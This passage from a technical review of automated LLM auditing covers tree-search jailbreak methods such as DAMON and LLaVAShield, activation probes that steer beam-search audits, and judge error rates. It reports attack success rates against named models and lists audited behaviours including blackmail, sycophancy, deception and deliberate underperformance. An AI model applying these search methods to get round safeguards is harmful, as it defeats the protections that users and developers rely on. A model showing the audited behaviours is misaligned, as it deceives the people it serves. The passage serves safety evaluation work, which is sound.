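| Gemini Pro | 57.6% | 28.1% | 38.5% |

Searching the target directly worked better than reusing prompts found on a stand-in model for four of the five targets. At a transfer rate of 3.5%, an evaluator would need about 29 prompts from the stand-in, on average, to get one success, compared with 1.3 at a rate of 75.8%. Prompts from Llama-2-7B, the harder of the two stand-ins, transferred better to all three closed models.

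Claude 2.1 is the exception. It refused almost everything, so a direct search may have had too few successes to learn from, while a search on the stand-in had plenty. The tests may also have used different criteria for success.

A stand-in is least useful for a fault that only the target has. If the refund agent mishandles one series of gift cards and the stand-in doesn't, nothing steers a search on the stand-in toward conversations that mention those cards. Anything the search finds counts as a witness only after the evaluator has run it on the real target.

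### Searching whole dialogues with DAMON

DAMON searches over multi-turn conversations and runs them on the real target. Each node holds the dialogue that the target has accepted so far, the messages it has refused, a score and a visit count. To expand a node, DAMON prompts an attack model, DeepSeek-V3, to replace the first refused message with up to five new ones. The attack model generates several versions using three preset patterns, and each version becomes a branch.

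For each branch, DAMON sends the remaining messages to the target one by one. GPT-4o rates the result from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counts as a success. UCT selects the next node, and the search stops after a success or ten iterations.

DAMON's nodes contain the target's own replies, so it can save an unlikely reply and build on it. The success rate fell substantially when Zhang and colleagues sent the messages DAMON had found without the preceding dialogue, so the witness is the whole conversation.

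DAMON's backup rule may weaken rare high scores. As written, each node up to the root averages its child's score into its own running mean, then passes that mean to its parent. Suppose a node has one visit and a score of 1, and a new branch below it scores 5. The node's mean rises to 3, and the root receives 3. In standard MCTS, the root would receive 5.

DAMON also never expands a node if the target has answered every message in it. Zhang and colleagues reason that such a dialogue has usually drifted from the original request. But DAMON would drop the branch too early if a refund agent politely answered every question for four turns and broke the rule on the sixth.

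The five targets were Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-2-13B, Llama-3-8B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, so these results are also dated. The table shows success rates averaged over the five models. ActorAttack, another multi-turn method, follows predefined patterns and does not use a tree.

| Benchmark | Tree of Attacks | ActorAttack | DAMON |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench (50 requests) | 40.0% | 61.2% | 90.0% |
| MaliciousInstruct | 67.4% | 83.4% | 92.0% |
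| HarmBench | 44.7% | 81.5% | 86.0% |

On HarmBench, ActorAttack achieves most of DAMON's lead over Tree of Attacks, so that lead probably comes from using several turns, which both methods do. On GPT-4o, ActorAttack scored 84.5% and DAMON 84.0%. Three human raters checked 20 GPT-4o results from each method and accepted 85% of DAMON's and 75% of ActorAttack's, a difference of two cases. DAMON's advantage was much larger on AdvBench.

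The baselines ran at their default settings rather than with an equal number of calls. DAMON and ActorAttack both averaged fewer than ten attempts, the fewest of the seven methods. But an attempt is one evaluated result, which is a dialogue with several replies for DAMON and a single reply for PAIR. DAMON took slightly longer to run than PAIR despite making fewer attempts.

Zhang and colleagues also tested DAMON with only one round of expansion, which removes almost all of the tree. The average success rate on HarmBench fell from 86.0% to 77.2%. This 8.8-point drop is the paper's closest measure of what deeper search adds, but it includes the effect of extra attempts, since later rounds also produce more dialogues. Using one pattern instead of three, with six candidates each time, lowered the average to 77.8%, so variety in the proposals mattered about as much as depth.

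### The reward formula in LLaVAShield

*LLaVAShield* (Huang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) used tree search to collect training data for a model that moderates conversations with text and images. Each node is the dialogue so far, including the images. An attacker model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, proposes the next turn, the target replies, and GPT-4o scores all the target's replies together from 1 to 5.

Selection uses PUCT. After adding a node at turn t, the search simulates up to k more turns on the real target, within a maximum dialogue length. It then takes the last score and rescales it:

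z = (s − 1) / 4

A final score of 1 gives a reward of 0, a score of 3 gives 0.5, and a score of 5 gives 1. The search passes this reward, z, back to the root.

In the refund test, suppose two candidate messages have equal priors of 0.5. The first has three visits and a mean reward of 0.25, and the second has one visit and a mean of zero. With c = 0.5, PUCT gives the first message 0.25 + 0.125 = 0.375 and the second 0 + 0.25 = 0.25, so the search continues from the first. The agent's next reply scores 2, and with k = 2 the simulated turns score 3 and 4. Only the last score counts, so the reward is (4 − 1) / 4 = 0.75. If the backup averages the rewards, the first message now has four visits and a mean of 0.375.

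Looking ahead gives credit to a turn that seems harmless until later. With k = 0, the same turn would have earned 0.25. Looking ahead requires two more calls each to the attacker, the target and the judge. Jao and Lampinen avoid some of these calls by reading value estimates from a model's activations.

A weakness of the rescaled score, as with partial credit generally, is that a branch that always ends with a score of 2 can outrank one that occasionally reaches 5.

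The search and later filtering produced 756 unsafe dialogues from 348 harmful goals and two target models. In a separate test, Huang and colleagues searched seven targets with the same settings on 60 goals. Success rates included 100% for Qwen2.5-VL-72B, 98.2% for GPT-4o, 90.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 73.8% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 51.7% for GPT-5-mini. The GPT-4o and Claude percentages can't come from exactly 60 goals. The exact figures match 55 out of 56 for GPT-4o and 45 out of 61 for Claude.

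The settings were the same for every target, so it is reasonable to compare them, though GPT-4o judged its own replies as well as the other models'. The test had no baseline without search, so it doesn't show how many of the same dialogues would have turned up in repeated conversations.

Tree search can also help train the auditor. DialTree-RPO, from 2026, combines tree search with reinforcement learning, so that the auditor learns from the dialogues the search explores. This moves some of the search's computation into training. If the trained auditor finds more failures, both its better messages and any search it still performs may have contributed.

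### ProbeLLM and the division of a budget

*PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) looks for ordinary mistakes, such as wrong answers to factual questions or faulty code. Each node is one completed test, consisting of a question, a verified reference answer, the target's reply and a mark for whether the reply was wrong. There are no further turns to simulate, so each step of the search writes one new question and calls the target once.

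The search first collects questions from existing benchmarks that the target gets wrong. It then builds two trees from them. The "macro" tree looks for failures on new topics, and the "micro" tree tries variations of known failures. In both, a generator model writes the questions and can search the web or run Python code to work out the reference answer.

For a macro question, the program converts earlier questions into vectors, groups similar ones and picks a typical example from each group. It gives these examples to the generator and prompts it for a question on a different topic. For a micro question, the generator changes a detail of an existing question, such as a name or an attribute, but keeps the same topic.

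The system uses the UCT formula, with the failure rate as the mean score, to choose which tree gets the next question and then to choose a node within that tree. Suppose the macro tree has produced 6 failures in 20 tests and the micro tree 32 in 80. With c = 0.5, the macro tree gets 0.30 + 0.24 = 0.54 and the micro tree gets 0.40 + 0.12 = 0.52. The next question goes to the macro tree, despite its lower failure rate. After each result, the system updates the counts on the whole path back to the root.

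However, the rule counts failures regardless of kind. In principle, Huang and colleagues want many distinct failure modes with enough examples of each, and they suggest a measure that stops counting a mode's failures above a limit. With a limit of five, ten failures of one kind would score 5, while five failures of each of two kinds would score 10, but the search gives both sets the same credit. Only the instructions to the macro generator push the search towards new topics.

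After the search, the program groups the failures by question and type of error. A language model describes each group after reading typical failures, borderline failures and similar questions that the target answered correctly. The correct answers help it avoid describing the weakness too broadly. For example, if the refund agent misreads dates written with the day first, its correct answers on other formats would show that the problem isn't with dates in general.

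Requiring a reference answer excludes open-ended behaviour but makes scoring more reliable. Five human raters agreed with the judge model on every case they checked. But they accepted only 93.6% of the reference answers, and a wrong reference can cause a correct reply to be marked as a failure. If the other 6.4% were wrong, they could account for up to about a fifth of the apparent failures of GPT-5.2, which failed 29% of its tests on average.

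The main experiment tested 12 models on 500 questions each, with 100 questions starting from each of five benchmarks. Questions cost at most 9.7 cents each on average, so testing a model cost less than $50. Llama-3.1-8B, an old and small model, failed an average of 80.0% of ProbeLLM's questions, compared with 50.4% for AutoDetect, another automated testing method, and 40.6% for PAIR. ProbeLLM also found 19 groups of failures on that model, compared with four from the existing benchmarks.

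These comparisons did not use equal numbers of calls. AutoDetect and PAIR each ran 200 trials, and a trial could include many questions. ProbeLLM also started from questions that the target had already failed, while the other two started from benchmark questions whether or not the target could answer them. This alone would raise ProbeLLM's failure rate, because the target is more likely to fail a variation of a question it has already failed. Huang and colleagues present AutoDetect and PAIR only as reference points, since PAIR has a different purpose.

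Failure rates rose with depth in the tree on four of the five benchmarks, which fits the idea that the search finds weak areas and stays in them. But failure rates had no consistent relationship with how the search split its effort between new and known areas. Huang and colleagues take this as support for adjusting the split during the search. The same result would appear if the split made little difference, and they report no run with a fixed split that could distinguish the two explanations.

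The failure rate depended on which model wrote the questions. GPT-5.2 failed an average of 32% of the questions written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 46% of those written by Llama-3.3-70B, the weaker generator. All four targets in this test failed more of Llama's questions, by 6 to 25 percentage points. Llama's questions may have been harder, or more of their reference answers may have been wrong.

### Separating search from proposals and extra samples

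The systems differ in almost every respect, so their success rates cannot show which part is responsible.

| System | Node | Proposes branches | Simulated | Score | Backed up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree of Attacks | One prompt | Attack model | One reply | Judge's rating | Nothing |
| BRT | One prompt | Fine-tuned Mistral-7B | No further turns | Judge's verdict plus bonuses and penalties | Total reward |
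| DAMON | Dialogue and refused messages | DeepSeek-V3 | Rest of the dialogue | Rating from 1 to 5 | Running mean |
| LLaVAShield | Dialogue with images | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Up to k more turns | Rating rescaled to 0–1 | Last score |
| ProbeLLM | One answered question | Generator with tools | One reply | Right or wrong | Failure count |

None of the comparisons above removes only the tree while keeping the proposing model, the judge and the number of target calls the same. Extra attempts alone can have a large effect. If each attempt has a 20% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 67% with five attempts and 89% with ten, so a method with ten attempts would beat one with five by 22 percentage points without any search. The effect is smaller when some requests almost never succeed, but in Skapars and Manino's tests, keeping the best of several ordinary conversations more than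 doubled one model's score. More attempts also give the judge more chances to report a false positive.

A cleaner test would run the same auditor with the same number of calls under three conditions. The auditor would restart every conversation in the first, continue from saved prefixes chosen at random in the second, and continue from saved prefixes chosen by UCT in the third. The gap between the first two would measure the benefit of saving prefixes, and the gap between the last two would measure the benefit of the value estimates.

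The evidence that better proposals help is stronger than the evidence for tree search. BRT's result fell by 38 points without its fine-tuned prompt writer, and changing ProbeLLM's generator while keeping the same search changed its results by up to 25 points. DAMON gained 8.8 points from deeper expansion, but this also produced extra dialogues. If those would have helped at all without the tree, the tree itself added less than 8.8 points.

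These benchmarks are also a poor test of search for rare behaviour. If a method succeeds within ten attempts, its chance of success per attempt is roughly one in ten, and simple repetition already works well at that rate. Saving an unlikely reply helps most when the behaviour is as rare as the refund agent's, and none of the papers tests its search on behaviour that rare.

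## Value estimates read from a model's activations

Sampling continuations can require far more replies from the agent than the search it guides. Suppose an audit of the refund agent lasts 12 turns, and a beam search runs four conversations at once and tries two candidate messages in each at every turn. The search needs 96 replies from the agent. Continuing each new prefix to the end once would take another 528. Continuing each prefix 20 times would take 10,560 more replies instead of 528, and 20 continuations are still too few to separate values of 0.01 and 0.05 reliably.

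A forecast estimates a prefix's value from the conversation so far, without continuing it. DeepMind's AlphaGo combined tree search with such a forecast. According to SmartGo, a maker of Go software, AlphaGo's value network learned from 30 million positions, each from a different game that the program had played to the end. Its estimates were less accurate than playing a position out with the program's best move-choosing network, but they took 15,000 times less computation, so a search can look at many more positions.

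For conversations, Jao and Lampinen test two kinds of forecast, one from a judge model that reads the transcript and one from the target model's own internal state.

### Asking a judge where the conversation is heading

Jao and Lampinen prompt Claude Opus 4.8 to predict, from 0 to 100, how strongly the target model will show the behaviour in the coming turns, whereas the judge in most audits rates what the target has already done. They instruct Claude to give a high rating when the target is softening, even if the behaviour has not appeared yet, and to base its forecast on the target's replies rather than on how hard the auditor is pushing. The program divides the rating by 100 and takes the median of three answers.

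If the refund agent promises to look for an exception, a judge that rates current behaviour might give the conversation 10, while one that predicts later behaviour might give it 60. The higher rating would keep the conversation in the beam until the customer asks for the refund.

This forecast needs no training and works on closed models. But making three calls for each of 96 prefixes adds 288 calls to an audit, and each call processes the whole transcript. A rating of 60 also need not match a refund in 60% of continuations, because the judge is not calibrated against actual outcomes.

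### Activations and linear probes

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, which it updates in a series of layers. Activations depend on the preceding text as well as the token itself, so the word "exception" has different activations in a promise than in a refusal.

A linear probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Suppose a model had only three activations per token, with values 2, −1 and 0.5, and the probe's weights were 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4. The output would be 0.6 − 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.7. Training adjusts the probe's weights until its outputs match known labels and leaves the language model unchanged.

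Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trace the method to Alain and Bengio, who applied it to image-recognition models. Azaria and Mitchell later trained classifiers on a language model's activations to predict whether a statement was true. Levinstein and Herrmann then showed that such classifiers could fail when a sentence was simply negated. A probe can therefore score well on its training data by detecting a feature that only correlates with the property of interest.

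A search requires estimates of what will happen later, but most probes detect something about the current text. Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) found in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* that activations can carry information about later outcomes. They gave harmful requests to open reasoning models and trained a probe to predict, from activations during the reasoning, whether the model would refuse in its final answer. For one 7-billion-parameter model, the probe's F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 69.1 on the StrongREJECT benchmark. GPT-4.1-nano, which used the text of the reasoning instead, scored 52.1. The probe could use activations from the first 20 sentences of reasoning to predict the safety of an answer that came up to 50 sentences later.

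The probe did not score highest on every measure. For a model based on Llama, its area under the precision-recall curve was 54.2, compared with 61.1 for a classifier that processed the text paragraph by paragraph. Predicting how a single answer will end is also easier in one respect than predicting how a conversation will end, because the conversation's outcome depends on messages the auditor hasn't written yet.

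Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, looked for something closer to a value function. They generated 300 conversations in which a model guesses a hidden rule, such as "include a dash", from positive and negative feedback. They compared Qwen3-8B's activations before and after the text met the rule, and found a direction that tracks whether the model's current approach is working. The same direction separated mathematics problems Qwen was confident about from those it wasn't. Pushing the activations along this direction made the model less likely to change its approach.

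However, this direction tracks success at the model's own task, which may have little to do with what the auditor is looking for. An improper refund could count as a success if the agent is trying to satisfy the customer, or as a failure if it is trying to follow the shop's rules. To guide an audit, a probe has to be trained on scores for the behaviour the auditor wants to find.

### Training a Value Probe

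Jao and Lampinen train their probes on recorded audits in which a judge has scored every exchange from 0 to 1. They work backwards from the end of each conversation tree to compute a training target for every prefix s. One version uses the mean over the recorded next exchanges and the other uses the maximum:

V_exp(s) = r(s) + 0.9 · mean of V_exp over the next prefixes

V_max(s) = r(s) + 0.9 · maximum of V_max over the next prefixes

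Here r(s) is the judge's score at s, and the target for a final prefix is its score. These are the earlier Bellman equations restricted to what the recorded audit explored.

In an example tree of three-turn refund conversations, the agent's first answer is neutral, and each later turn has two branches. In the second turn, the agent either promises to look for an exception or restates the 30-day rule. After the promise, one continuation ends in a refund and the other in a hesitant refusal. After the restated rule, both continuations end in flat refusals.

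| Prefix ends with | Judge's score | Expected target | Maximum target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn 3: refund | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Turn 3: hesitant refusal | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Turn 3: flat refusal (both) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Turn 2: promise | 0.3 | 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.84 | 0.3 + 0.9 × 1.0 = 1.20 |
| Turn 2: restated rule | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Turn 1: neutral answer | 0.1 | 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.42 = 0.48 | 0.1 + 0.9 × 1.20 = 1.18 |

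Most of the promise's value comes from the refund that followed it. A probe trained on many such examples can learn to assign high values to promises before any refund appears.

The probe's output ranks branches and is not a probability. The targets add up scores from several turns, so they can exceed 1. Two of them do, and the first target for a 12-turn conversation that scored 1 at every turn would be about 7.18. The probe's formula is linear, so it can also produce negative numbers.

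The other half of the training data comes from the target model. For each prefix, Jao and Lampinen take the activations at one layer and average them over all the tokens of the latest exchange, including the auditor's message. If h is this average and w the list of weights, the estimate is

V̂ = w · h

The probe's weights are fitted by least squares, which minimises the squared differences between the estimates and the targets. Each behaviour and model size has its own probe, and the layer to use is chosen using held-back data.

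Averaging gives every token equal weight. If a promise takes up 12 of the 200 tokens in an exchange, its own activations make up only 6% of the average, although the activations of later tokens may also reflect it.

Jao and Lampinen first tried probes that subtract the average activations of negative examples from those of positive ones. That method needs a yes/no label for each example, so it can't use the difference between a target of 0.48 and one of 0.84.

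Their early experiments also showed how much the training examples matter. They compared four ways of pairing a conversation that shows a behaviour with one that doesn't, and measured the probes by AUC, the chance of ranking a positive example above a negative one. When a separate model wrote the contrasting reply, the probe had an AUC of 0.94 on similar pairs but only 0.51, about chance, on pairs made in other ways, apparently because it had learned to recognise the second model's style. Branching from an earlier turn gave 0.64 on similar pairs and 0.61 on the others. Mixing all four methods in equal parts raised the average on the different kinds of pairs to 0.72.

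### Beam search against a Petri audit

The main experiment used Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, at 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. The 18 behaviours came from Bloom's default list and included sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), blackmail and disregard for animal welfare. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the auditor's messages.

Each beam search was the same size as the refund example, with four live conversations, two candidate messages in each and 12 turns. The four versions differed only in how they chose which four of the eight candidates to keep. One chose at random, two used probes and one used the judge's forecast. The fifth method was an ordinary Petri audit, in which the auditor decides when to roll back. Jao and Lampinen ran every method ten times for each behaviour and model size.

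Each Petri audit stopped once it had used as many tokens as the matching beam search. The auditor's and the target's tokens were counted separately, and the later of the two cut-offs applied, which favours Petri. The matched budget excludes the compute used for the forecasting judge and for the recorded audits that the probes were trained on.

An audit's result is the highest score that a judge, also Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave to any exchange in it. This measure has its own weaknesses. The table shows the average over the 18 behaviours, with 95% intervals of ±0.07 to ±0.11.

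| Method | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petri audit | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Beam search, random selection | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Beam search, expected-value probe | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Beam search, maximum-value probe | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Beam search, judge's forecast | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.76 |

These scores are mainly useful for comparison, as Anthropic advises for Petri's scores. A score of 0.80 doesn't mean that 80% of audits found the behaviour.

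Some behaviours are much easier to elicit than others, so the best comparison averages the difference between two methods on each behaviour. Random beam search beat Petri by 0.24 ± 0.11 on the smallest model, 0.15 ± 0.10 on the middle one and 0.15 ± 0.11 on the largest. Selecting with probes instead of at random added another 0.06 to 0.10, and all six intervals excluded zero. Roughly 60% to 80% of the probe-guided search's advantage over Petri therefore came from the search structure and the rest from the value estimates.

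This is close to the three-way test that would separate the benefit of saved prefixes from the benefit of choosing among them. The second comparison, between random selection and the probes, is cleaner because both use the same auditor, number of candidates and number of turns.

The comparison with Petri changes several things at once. Jao and Lampinen credit the gain from search structure to following several conversations and to scoring alternatives again at each turn. But the random version ignores scores when it chooses which conversations to keep, so scoring can't explain its lead over Petri. The beam search also takes the rollback decision away from the auditor and always runs for 12 turns. Any of these differences could have contributed to that lead.

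*Audit tools of the trade* (2026) reports that giving Petri auditors different resources for audits of coding agents can change what the auditors elicit. A better-informed Petri auditor might therefore have narrowed the gap.

The search design may have limited how much the value signal could help. The search keeps half of its candidates at each turn, so even random selection keeps the best candidate half the time. A search with ten candidates per conversation would depend more on accurate ranking, so it would probably show more clearly how good the estimates are.

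### Probe or judge

The probes ranked branches about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 did as a judge. Their average results were within 0.05 of the judge's at every model size, and the difference was consistent with zero in four of the six comparisons. The judge did better than the expected-value probe on the smallest model but worse than the same kind of probe on the largest, where the judge's gain over random selection was only 0.04 ± 0.07.

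A probe adds almost no computation during the search, because the target model already computes the activations while writing its reply. Most of the work comes beforehand, in collecting and scoring audits for every behaviour. A probe is therefore worth building if it will be used over many audits, but a forecasting judge is more practical for a single audit of a new behaviour.

Jao and Lampinen also report that the probes ranked exchanges flagged by the judge above unflagged ones more than 80% of the time. A probe could reach this figure by telling easy scenarios from hard ones, but a beam search often has to choose between two continuations of the same conversation. In the VinePPO experiments, a value network that tracked overall difficulty well was close to chance at choosing the next step. The search's gain over random selection is better evidence that the probes can choose between continuations,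 because every version of the search ran the same scenarios.

In *ThoughtProbe*, Wang and Xu (2025) guided tree search with a probe, a classifier on the model's hidden activations that ranked branches of its reasoning. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) report that a small subset of neurons is enough to predict the value of a state. Both studies concern how well the model is doing at its own task.

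### Why the mean and the maximum give similar results

The maximum-value probe beat the expected-value probe by 0.04 ± 0.03 on the smallest model. On the other two, the difference was about 0.01 and could be zero.

With two candidates, the maximum exceeds the mean by half the gap between them. If two branches have values of 0.5 and 0.4, backing up the maximum instead of the mean raises the target by only 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045. The difference grows with the number of candidates. If the values are normally distributed, the best of two is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of ten is 1.54 above it.

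A beam search also uses only the order of the estimates, so if taking the maximum instead of the mean raises every prefix's estimate by the same amount, the search keeps the same conversations. The two rules disagree only when some prefixes have more varied continuations than others. Suppose two possible next messages lead to values of 0.4 and 0.4 after one prefix, and 0.7 and 0 after another. The second prefix has a lower mean but a higher maximum, and it is the better choice for an auditor who needs only one example and can try both messages.

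Jao and Lampinen offer two other explanations. A linear formula may be too simple to capture the gap between the best continuation and the average one. The judge's errors also accumulate over several turns, which could hide a small difference between the two rules. They suggest testing with more candidates or measuring how many turns the behaviour takes to appear.

### Learning from a weaker model's audits

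Training a probe on the target model's own audits is difficult if the model rarely misbehaves. Most sets of a thousand ordinary conversations with the refund agent contain no improper refund. If the judge gives no partial credit, every target in such a set is zero, and the best-fitting probe would output zero for every input.

Jao and Lampinen get around this by using audits of a smaller model that misbehaves more often. They run the audit conversations through the target model, record its activations, and train the probe to predict the judge's scores from those activations. The training data is off-policy because it includes none of the target's own replies.

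The original activations would be useless because the models' activation lists differ in length. The weights are specific to the target model, and only the conversations and scores carry over.

The table shows how well these probes guided searches on larger models. Claude Opus 4.8 scored the Gemma 4 audits, so the last column is not comparable with the others.

| Ranking | Training audits | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 4 31B |
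|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum-value probe | Same model | 0.80 | 0.80 | – |
| Maximum-value probe | Gemma 3 4B | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Expected-value probe | Same model | 0.79 | 0.81 | – |
| Expected-value probe | Gemma 3 4B | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Random selection | None | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.68 |

On the two larger Gemma 3 models, probes trained on the smallest model's audits did as well as probes trained on the target's own audits. On Gemma 4 31B, a newer model, they beat random selection by 0.11 on average and did better on 15 of the 18 behaviours. A developer could therefore train probes on old audits and use them as soon as a new model is ready.

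However, the experiment did not test the hardest case, a model that rarely misbehaves. Random beam search already reached average peak scores of about 0.7 on all three targets, so these models misbehaved fairly readily under audit. A model that fails once in 10,000 conversations might fail for different reasons from a small model that fails often.

The probe's training labels also describe what the smaller model would do next. If a promise usually leads to a refund with the smaller model but never with the target model, the probe will still rank promises highly. It also can't learn that a discontinued gift card matters if the smaller model handles those cards correctly. The search runs on the target model, so any refund it finds is genuine, but the probe may lead it to the wrong conversations.

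Papernotes' *The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation* summarises a study that compared four kinds of training data. It reports that probes for behaviours evident in the text held up well on new data, but probes for deception, sycophancy and deliberate underperformance were much more fragile. *Value Probes* averages over all 18 behaviours, which could hide poor transfer on a few of them.

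### Untested settings and Monte Carlo tree search

No other group appears to have published a replication of these results. All the target models are from the Gemma family, and the experiments cover only one discount factor, one way of averaging activations and one layer per model.

Those choices could matter. Bajwa and Poesio compared three ways of combining activations across tokens on Llama-3.1-8B, and found that the best method and the best layer both depended on the behaviour and the data. Their probes detected current behaviour, so the results may not carry over exactly, but they make it unlikely that one setting suits all 18 behaviours equally well.

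A probe also needs access to activations, which rules out closed models unless the developer runs the audit. Developers can run probes at scale. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes misuse-detection probes that Google has deployed in user-facing versions of Gemini. It reports that combining probes with a prompted classifier gave the best accuracy while using little compute. An audit could similarly rank every candidate with a probe and use a judge only when the scores are close.

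Jao and Lampinen suggest adding the probe's weights to the target's activations to see whether this brings out the behaviour without a search. A probe that ranks well might not work when used this way. Bajwa and Poesio compared directions from logistic regression, a standard way of fitting a yes/no classifier, with differences between average activations. For deception and for recognising high-stakes situations, logistic regression was better at detection and the difference of averages was better at changing the model's output. The reverse was true for sycophancy.

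Jao and Lampinen also sketch a version with Monte Carlo tree search but have not run it. The auditor's probabilities for its candidate messages would serve as the prior, and the probe would estimate the value of each new prefix. The program would sample real continuations only where the probe's estimates were close. The averages in the finished tree could then be used to train a better probe.

Such a search would first need to rescale the estimates, because an exploration constant chosen for scores between 0 and 1 could be far too small for values that reach 7.18. Adding up scores also favours early prefixes, which have more turns ahead. If every turn scores 0.5, the target is about 3.6 at the first of 12 turns and 0.95 at the eleventh. Beam search avoids this problem because it compares only prefixes at the same turn, but a best-first search would keep returning to the start of the conversation.

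## When value estimates mislead the search

A branch can have a high estimate because its continuations happened to go well or because the judge scored them too high. A search that always follows the highest estimate therefore selects lucky and misjudged branches along with good ones.

### The luckiest of fifty branches

Suppose an auditor has saved 50 openings of the refund conversation, and each leads to an improper refund in exactly 5% of continuations. The auditor samples 20 continuations of each. A given opening has only a 1.6% chance of producing four or more refunds, which would give it a measured rate at least four times its true rate. But the chance that at least one of the 50 openings does so is about 55%. On average, the highest of the 50 estimates is about 18%.

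Each estimate is unbiased on its own, but reporting only the highest of the 50 introduces an upward bias. Larger samples reduce this bias slowly. If the auditor raises the number of continuations per opening from 20 to 100, the total rises from 1,000 to 5,000, and the highest estimate still averages about 10.5%.

The chosen opening's rate is also overestimated when some openings really are better. Suppose five of the 50 openings lead to a refund in 30% of continuations and the others never do. The auditor will almost certainly correctly pick one of the five, but that opening's measured rate will average 42% rather than the true 30%.

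The remedy is to choose an opening using one batch of continuations and estimate its rate from another. In the first example, the auditor picks the best-looking opening, samples 200 new continuations of it and reports only those results. The new estimate is 5% on average, with a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. The extra batch adds a fifth to the compute used by the search. Including the original 20 results would raise the average estimate to 6.2%, so the auditor has to leave them out.

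The auditor should fix the size of the new batch in advance. Stopping as soon as the rate looks high would bring the bias back. So would testing the second-best and third-best openings in turn and reporting only the one with the highest new rate. If several openings get new batches, the report should include the results for all of them.

Tree search also underestimates some branches. UCT visits a branch less often after poor early results, so an estimate that is too low by chance tends to stay low, while further visits correct one that is too high. The averages in a finished tree are therefore unsuitable as estimates of how often a behaviour occurs, even for branches that nobody singled out.

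Sampling new continuations corrects for a lucky first batch, but not for the judge's errors. If the judge scores a certain kind of reply wrongly, it will do so again in the second batch.

### When most flags are false

The shop's date-checking code makes few mistakes, but no program can check for behaviours such as flattery or deception. Suppose a model judges the transcripts instead, and the behaviour occurs in 1 of every 10,000. The judge catches 90% of real cases and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the others.

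A million transcripts contain 100 real cases, of which the judge catches 90. It also flags about 1,000 of the 999,900 clean transcripts. Only 90 of about 1,090 flags are correct, or 8%, and the flagged share is 11 times the true rate. In general, the share of correct flags is

t · p / (t · p + f · (1 − p))

where p is the rate of the behaviour, t is the share of real cases that the judge catches, and f is the share of clean transcripts that it wrongly flags. For half the flags to be correct in this example, f would have to be about 9 in 100,000.

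Published error rates are far higher than that. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compared its automated judge with human labels for 600 attempts to elicit harmful replies. The judge wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failed attempts and missed 23.6% of the successful ones. The false-flag rate reached 7.6% for chemical threats, and the judge missed a third of the successful attempts in biology. The labellers re-examined only the cases where they had disagreed with the judge, which can only lower the measured error rates.

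*What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) ran eight judges on the same 1,040 replies, of which people had labelled 48 as successful attacks. The measured attack success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7% depending on the judge. In *SARSteer* (2025), a human check of 500 replies from models that process audio found that the judge had raised 43 false alarms and missed 3 cases.

The table applies these error rates to a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 transcripts.

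| Judge | Clean replies wrongly flagged | Real cases missed | Correct flags at a rate of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Security Leaderboard* | 2.3% | 23.6% | 1 in 300 |
| *SARSteer* | 13.7% | 1.6% | 1 in 1,400 |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.6% | 44% | 1 in 110 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 2.0% | 6% | 1 in 220 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 4.5% | 73% | 1 in 1,700 |

The last three rows use the counts in *What Counts as Attack Success?*. The last column is only a rough guide, because these tests contained many borderline replies, and a judge may make fewer mistakes on ordinary conversations.

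A judge can flag about the right number of replies but mostly the wrong ones. OpenAI Moderation flagged 58 of the 1,040 replies (5.6%), close to the 48 (4.6%) that people had labelled as successful, but only 13 replies were in both groups.

The success rate also depends on the cut-off. When one judge rated the replies from 1 to 5, the rate was 4.6% if a 3 or higher counted as a success and 1.3% if only a 5 did. DAMON, the dialogue search described earlier, counts only a 5.

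In a random sample, an evaluator who knows the judge's error rates can correct for them:

p = (share flagged − f) / (t − f)

In the example, this gives (0.00109 − 0.001) / 0.899, or 1 in 10,000. But if the evaluator believes f is 0.0011 instead of 0.001, the corrected rate is negative. The correction works for common behaviours but not when false flags outnumber real cases.

Measuring f precisely enough takes a lot of reading. By the 3/n rule, to show that f is below 1 in 1,000, a person would have to check about 3,000 clean transcripts and find no false flags. Many validations are much smaller. *SIRAJ* (2025), which tests tool-using agents, reports that its judge agreed with people on 94% of 100 cases. Even perfect agreement on 100 clean cases would be compatible with a false-flag rate of 3%.

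For an evaluator who needs only one real example of the behaviour, reading the flagged transcripts takes less work. Since 8% of them are real cases, the evaluator has to read about 12 on average to find each one. The missed cases are harder to count, because there are only 10 among almost a million unflagged transcripts. To estimate how many the judge misses, the evaluator can run it on confirmed cases from other sources and see how many it flags, though these may be easier to recognise than the ones it misses.

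### Searching towards the judge's mistakes

In a random sample, the judge's false-flag rate stays the same however many transcripts the evaluator draws. A search changes which transcripts the judge sees by moving towards those with high scores, whether or not the scores are correct.

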